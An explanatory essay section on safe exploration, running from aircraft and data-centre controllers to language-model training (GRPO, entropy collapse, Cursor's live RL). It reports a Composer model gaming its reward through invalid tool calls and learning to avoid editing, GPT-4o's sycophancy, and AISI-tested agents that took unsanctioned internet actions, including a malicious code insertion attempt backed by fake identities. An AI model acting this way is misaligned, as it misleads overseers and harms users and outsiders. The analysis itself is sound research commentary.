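In 2018, Lazic and colleagues at Google let a controller learn to cool a large server floor by adjusting fan speeds and the flow of chilled water. It started with little prior knowledge, varied these inputs at random within a safe range for a few hours, and then fitted a linear model. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the controller then used the model to plan a sequence of inputs, applied only the first, and planned again from new measurements at each step. Because of this replanning, the method, called model predictive control, can correct for disturbances and some model error. In a trial alongside the existing local controllers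 and a certainty-equivalent controller, it cooled the floor safely and cost-efficiently.

Restricting the random inputs worked because engineers already knew a range of settings that was safe for hours at a time. Trying random inputs within that range is the kind of repeatable safe experiment that the theory of hard limits requires, but an aircraft at the start of re-entry has nothing comparable.

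Savings can quickly repay the cost of such experiments. If exploration raises the cost of cooling by 20 per cent for five hours, it adds one hour's normal cost. A controller that then saves 10 per cent recovers this in ten hours.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a review from September 2026, says that one family of learned controllers has reportedly cut cooling costs by low double-digit percentages. Google and DeepMind reported in 2022 that learned controllers cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent in live trials at two commercial sites. These figures don't measure regret, because they compare the learned controllers with existing controls, not with the best possible ones. The same controller would look better against a badly tuned baseline. The review also criticises many studies for reporting how accurately a model predicts load or energy use without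 measuring how much energy it saves.

Much of the other evidence comes from controllers that never explored on a real cooling system. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, trained a controller entirely in a building simulator and improved on the simulator's built-in model-based controller by 22 per cent. Exploring in simulation could not overheat a real server, but the 22 per cent figure depends on how accurate the simulator is.

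*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) added limits on the temperature and humidity of the air supplied to the servers, and evaluated its controllers with data recorded at a test site in the tropics. Using recorded data avoids the danger of live experiments, but the data contain little information about actions the earlier controller seldom took, so a new policy that relies on those actions still needs a cautious live trial.

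### Robots

Research on safe exploration in robots long relied on simulated benchmarks. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, simulated robots move to targets or push objects while avoiding hazards. The benchmark counts unsafe steps separately from the reward. A typical experiment allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps and ran for 10 million steps. An agent that met this limit exactly from the first episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training. Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor that is also simulated, offers more robots and tasks.

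On a real robot, every failure takes time and may break something, so researchers often have a person ready to take over. In a 2025 *Science Robotics* paper, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting computer memory into a motherboard. Training started from human demonstrations, and an operator took over whenever the robot was about to go wrong. The robot also learned from these corrections. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training and ended with success rates near 100 per cent. The operator intervened less often as training went on.

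A high final success rate doesn't show how many attempts failed during training. Here learning also required the operator's attention, which prevented failures that would otherwise appear in the record. Comparing such methods would require the number of interventions, failed attempts and manual resets during training, as well as the final result.

### What the protections achieved

| Machine | Running cost of exploration | Excursions | Main protection |
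|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 | Slight oscillation, rarely noticeable | Loss of roll control on two flights, then a fatal break-up | Minimum gain, manual controls |
| Citation II | 20 to 25 seconds without feedback per trial | Deviations from level flight, inverted models | Simulation, steady start, one axis at a time |
| Google server floor | A few hours of random inputs | None reported | Restricted inputs |
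| Robot arms | 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks | Operator intervened to prevent them | Human takeover |

Only the X-15 crossed a limit with fatal consequences, when the loads exceeded its structural strength. No team ran the same machine without protection, so nobody can say how many failures simulation, input limits or a human operator prevented. Simulation didn't prevent all of them, since the Citation's controller had been through simulation and ground tests before it inverted its model twice in its first four flight trials.

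## Language models and online services that learn from use

Most language models don't learn while people are using them. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token at random from a probability distribution. This distribution depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, after which the model has no equivalent of the controller's loop of estimating and acting. The loop exists during training, in a few products that developers retrain on live use, and in agents that learn from the results of their own actions within a task.

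### Four settings

- Weights fixed after release. Use may produce logs, but the model stays the same until the developer trains a new version.
- Reinforcement learning in closed training environments. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or coding jobs on a simulated computer, and training makes successful attempts more likely.
- Updates from live traffic. The developer turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and sends the new version back to the same users, sometimes within hours.
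- Learning within one task. The weights stay fixed, but an agent reads the results of its earlier actions, and these influence what it does next. Researchers call this in-context learning.

No one has counted the systems that learn from use, but developers' accounts give a rough picture. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called their live training unusual, because most other developers train on fixed data and release a new model every few months. GitHub, for example, has improved a similar product through several separate model updates. In March 2026 the makers of Cursor, a code editor, described live training of a larger model, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, still name simulated environments as the primary way to train coding models. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*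 offers an open-source version of the live method that other developers can use.

Almost any agent that takes several steps and reads the results learns in context, but deliberate exploration is less common. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Look Before You Leap* that earlier methods mostly prepared knowledge of the environment in advance, in the model's weights or in manuals, so the agent never learned to gather that knowledge itself.

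### When a group of answers gives no signal

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, study a leading method for training on checkable tasks. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to one problem, say eight.
2. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
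4. Adjust the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight have the same score, every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight independent answers all get the same score, and so give no signal, is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is below 1 per cent when p is 0.5, but 43 per cent when p is 0.9 and 92 per cent when p is 0.99. Losing the signal does little harm when p is this high, because the model has little left to learn about the problem. But the formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves only once in a hundred attempts also gives no signal 92 per cent of the time.

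Across five model sizes, He and colleagues found that 28 to 45 per cent of groups had identical scores. Loss curves and accuracy did not reveal the problem. In 245 training configurations, the share of these groups early in training explained 62 per cent of the variance in final accuracy. That doesn't show how much of the poor performance the groups caused, because a problem set that is too hard for a model produces both uniform failure and low accuracy. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that such groups tended to become more common during training, because the model became consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others.

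A second way to lose the signal is closer to lost excitation in control. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages within a group always add up to zero. Suppose that all eight answers begin with the same method and only some succeed. If the answers are equally long, the updates to the probability of choosing that method cancel, apart from side effects through shared weights. The model can still learn to carry out the method better, but it gets no evidence on whether another method would be better, just as a controller with a fixed gain gets no evidence on whether another gain would be better.

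The table shows how this affects a better method that the model seldom tries. The last column assumes plain policy-gradient training with a single choice between two methods, and uses the average update.

| Share of answers using the better method | Chance that none of eight uses it | Relative time until half use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 1 |
| 1% | 92% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 76 |

The average update always moves this model toward the better method, so the model is never strictly stuck, unlike a least-squares agent with a self-confirming model. But a training run has a limited budget, so learning that takes 76 times as long may never happen.

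### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually measure how varied a model's output is by its entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens and averaged over the text. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice with odds of 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.056. Entropy collapse is a drop in entropy to a very low level during training.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed why entropy tends to fall. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50. If training rewards the likely token and the probabilities move to 0.9 and 0.1, entropy falls to 0.33. If it rewards the unlikely one and they move to 0.7 and 0.3, entropy rises to 0.61. A reasonably good model already gives high probability to tokens that lead to success, so updates that lower entropy dominate.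 *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that these updates consistently outweigh those that raise entropy.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. The effect of this fall compounds over many tokens. If those averages held throughout a 100-token passage, the effective number of different passages would drop from about 150 million to about 1,100. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) notes that the remaining passages may not be good ones, because for some problems the probability can concentrate on wrong lines of reasoning.

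Cui and colleagues trained 11 models for 2,400 steps each. On average, the first 200 steps accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance. They fitted the relation

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training data. When H is small, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so the formula makes the remaining improvement roughly proportional to the remaining entropy. Performance can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

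This fit doesn't prove that losing variety ends the learning, since both curves would also level off if the model had learned what it could from the problems. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the relation by adding a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy then stayed around that level, but accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. The one model tested, which had 7 billion parameters, therefore improved without using up its entropy. Its higher final accuracy also suggests that the entropy collapse had been holding it back. Cui and colleagues caution that their formula may not be universal.

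Entropy is also an imperfect measure of exploration. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) describes a toy model in which rewarding answers for following a format changed total entropy by 2.45 nats but did not change exploration. Exploration depended on variety at the few points where the answer could take a different course. Similarly, in control, the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix matters more than the sum of its eigenvalues.

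### Restoring variety

One remedy is to loosen the limit on each update. GRPO normally removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20 per cent at a time, so a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 only to 0.012. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit to 28 per cent, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. Less varied training problems made the collapse worse.

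He and colleagues add made-up scores to groups in which every answer has the same score. Adding a single score of 0.5 to eight correct answers gives each of them an advantage of 0.35, and adding one of 0.1 to eight wrong answers gives each −0.35. This restores the update without adding information about which of the eight is best. Making eight wrong answers less likely does shift probability towards answers the model hasn't tried, while making eight correct ones more likely may reduce variety further. The method improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, so an update can be useful even without new evidence, an effect with no obvious counterpart in least squares.

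*Long-MDR* (2026) treats low entropy as a problem only if it keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. When that happens, its algorithm returns to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the collapse, restores the optimiser's state, and continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. It adds no extra pressure to explore at the start, when the model already explores widely and more randomness could disrupt useful behaviour it has just found. MacRae's controller also experimented less when it could expect to learn anyway. The main difference is the rollback, since a damaged aircraft cannot be restored from a saved copy.

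### How sealed the environment is

Failures in a sealed training environment mostly waste computing time. The developer can delete the simulated computer and start again from an identical one, so a bad attempt doesn't use up any safety margin. Such environments provide the safe, repeatable experiments that the theory requires.

A sandbox can fail without anyone noticing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which its model Claude had been told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it. *Let It Flow*, a 2025 paper from Alibaba, reports that the first sign of agents acting outside their intended sandbox during training came from a firewall, not from the training curves.

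In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well agents could attack simulated networks. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

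This test shows why experiments in an open environment can't be assumed to be repeatable. One agent left public messages and instructions, which later agents found and used. Starting a new run reset the simulated network but not the internet, so the later runs started from different conditions. The activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI's security monitoring raised the alarm. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. Because the test used finished models, it doesn't measure how often exploration during training causes harm.

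Even a sealed environment may be a poor guide to how a model will behave later. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. The developer then has good data about training but not about production, much as an engineer who has tested a ship only at small rudder angles doesn't know how it responds at large ones.

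### Cursor's live training

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. In 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

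0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent.

The model gets no evidence about suggestions it doesn't show, so if it wrongly rates one kind below the threshold and never shows it, the data can't reveal the mistake. Policy-gradient training depends on some randomness for this reason, and at Cursor's scale very little is enough. Suppose one kind of suggestion accounts for 1 per cent of requests, or 4 million a day. Showing it once in a thousand cases would provide 4,000 decisions a day. If users accept 40 per cent, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. If they accept only 10 per cent, the experiment produces 3,600 unwanted suggestions in 4 million requests, which is a small annoyance in total and for any single user.

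Unlike least squares, this kind of training can't rely on old data. The basic policy gradient is valid only for actions drawn from the current policy, so each update makes earlier data less suitable. Cursor therefore has to release a version, collect reactions and train again, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions in total for the same number of requests. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

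By 2026 Cursor was using live data to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle takes about five hours, and a new version must pass a set of tests before release. In a comparison with the previous version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response times by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these modest improvements.

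They also describe two failures. In the first, the training system discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to one of the tools it uses to read files and run commands. The model learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose it completes 90 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, and there are equally many of each. If every task is counted, its success rate is 55 per cent. If it makes an invalid call on every hard task, its recorded success rate rises to 90 per cent, although it now completes only 45 per cent of all tasks. Like the person who stopped tossing a coin at a convenient moment, the model influenced which results were recorded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

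In the second failure, the model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It began to edit much less often, until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The outcome resembles turn-off in a cautious controller, but turn-off is caused by uncertainty. Here the reward made inaction too attractive, and more exploration alone would not have corrected that.

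### OpenAI's rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited such behaviour.

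This was a separate release that used feedback from earlier traffic, so the loop was much slower than Cursor's. The checks before release still missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday the company started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fallback worked, but by then the update had been live for several days on a service that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used each week. Restoring the previous version couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the update's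 advice.

The measure of success shifted first, because OpenAI had changed the reward. The inputs had also been shifting. OpenAI noted that people were asking for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before, and flattery does more harm there than in a request for code. There is less evidence that the update changed the users themselves. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions evolve. If flattery made people want more of it, retraining on their ratings could lead to a performatively stable model that serves them badly. A brief trial would probably not detect this.

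At Cursor, the developers' goal stayed the same, but the model found gaps between that goal and the reward. An inaccurate estimate of how the system responds was not the main problem in either case, so a low-regret agent would have optimized the same flawed rewards more efficiently.

### Exploring within a task

An agent with fixed weights may still have to find out how an unfamiliar website, program or building works. Ye and colleagues placed language-model agents in three simulated text environments involving household objects, science experiments and crafting. The agents had up to 100 steps to explore and no task to complete. The researchers had listed important places, objects and possible actions as checkpoints, and counted how many each agent found. They then gave each agent's notes to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured whether it completed more tasks with the notes than without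 them.

| Explorer | Checkpoints found | Change in task success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 13% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 19% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | +8.6 |

The small open models explored poorly, and their notes made performance slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, found most of the checkpoints. Developers have released several stronger generations since, so the weakness of the small models is poor evidence about the current leading ones. Coverage doesn't fully determine how useful the notes are, since training Qwen3-4B on tasks lowered its coverage but made its notes less harmful.

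Task training with GRPO reduced exploration in both models that Ye and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 50 steps before training and about 9 after, out of a possible 100. Training that rewards only finished tasks can therefore make an agent explore less when it meets something new.

Ye and colleagues reversed this by devoting one training attempt in six to exploration and rewarding the agent for the share of checkpoints it found. Qwen3-4B's task success rose from 73.9 per cent with task training alone to 77.2 per cent with exploration training, and to 79.5 per cent if it could also explore before starting. In failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks repeated an action 63 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents with exploration training repeated an action 25 per cent of the time and recovered from an error 20 per cent of the time.

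The success rates don't account for the steps used to explore. Claude Opus 4.5 explored for about 86 steps on average, which is a lot for a single household task. If the same notes served 100 tasks, exploration would add less than one step per task, and about nine more tasks would succeed. Too little exploration can be worse than none, since notes from only 10 steps lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate in the household environment.

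Language gives these agents a source of prior belief that ordinary controllers don't have. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave actions names that suggested how good each one was. Models explored less with these names, which improved performance if the names matched the rewards and made it much worse if they didn't.

A misleading name can do more harm when it discourages an agent than when it encourages one. Suppose an agent always picks the slot machine with the higher estimated payout rate. One machine pays out 20 per cent of the time, but its name carries as much weight with the agent as 50 wins in 60 past games. If the agent knows of another machine that pays out 30 per cent of the time, it will switch after about 320 games. But if a discouraging name makes the better machine seem to pay out 10 per cent of the time, and the agent knows of an alternative that pays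 out 20 per cent, it will never try the better machine. Optimistic algorithms are designed to avoid this mistake.

### How far the comparison goes

The control problem and the four settings differ most in what the agent can repeat or undo.

| Setting | Need to explore | Known safe fallback | Repeatable safe experiments | Stable law | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR with unknown A and B | Yes | Stabilising gain, by assumption | Yes, because disturbances fade | Yes, by assumption | Operator |
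| Fixed weights | Not during use | Earlier release | Not needed | No, because uses change | Users, through errors that remain |
| Closed training | Yes | Saved checkpoint | Yes, if the seal and reset work | Yes, while tasks and scoring stay the same | Developer, in computing time |
| Live traffic | Yes | Earlier version, but effects on users remain | Often for code suggestions, less so for personal advice | No, because users can adapt | Users |
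| Within one task | In unfamiliar environments | Stopping or asking a person, if no harm is under way | Reading a file, but not sending a message | Usually, for a short task | User and sometimes outsiders |

A few of the theorems apply beyond linear control. The martingale argument holds under the same conditions, including a fixed law, so an analyst can use its confidence bounds for a linear model fitted to a service's logs, but not for the language model's own weights. Farina and Perdomo's result on repeated retraining doesn't require linear dynamics, but the developer would need a low-regret algorithm and would have to answer each request with a randomly chosen past version. A service that answers every request with the newest version doesn't meet that condition. Saligrama's limit on precommitment information could apply to an agent with irreversible actions if someone could specify the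 possible dangers and how likely each observation would be under them, but nobody can yet do that for an agent on the open internet.

The √T regret rate, the Lai-Wei condition and controller identifiability apply here only by analogy, because their proofs rely on linear models. This matters most for the finding that exploration sacrifices little performance. Simchowitz and Foster warned that random exploration can take exponentially long in problems with discrete choices, and writing a long proof or program is such a problem. Cursor can explore with little loss of performance because it has an enormous number of short interactions, not because of the mathematics of LQR.

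There is a good case against making the comparison. He et al. describe mathematical reasoning as a contextual bandit, a problem in which an answer has no effect on the next question. No state carries over, so nothing can grow out of control between problems. GRPO doesn't estimate dynamics or compute the best policy for an estimated model, so the failures of certainty equivalence don't apply to it. Low entropy can also be the right result, since there is little reason to keep trying other methods once a model has found a reliable one.

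These objections are weaker for agents that act over many steps. Their actions change files, accounts and other people's decisions, so the state carries over from one step to the next, and an early mistake can limit what an agent can do or learn later. Developers can restore the agent's weights from a checkpoint in minutes, but may be unable to restore the system it was acting on.
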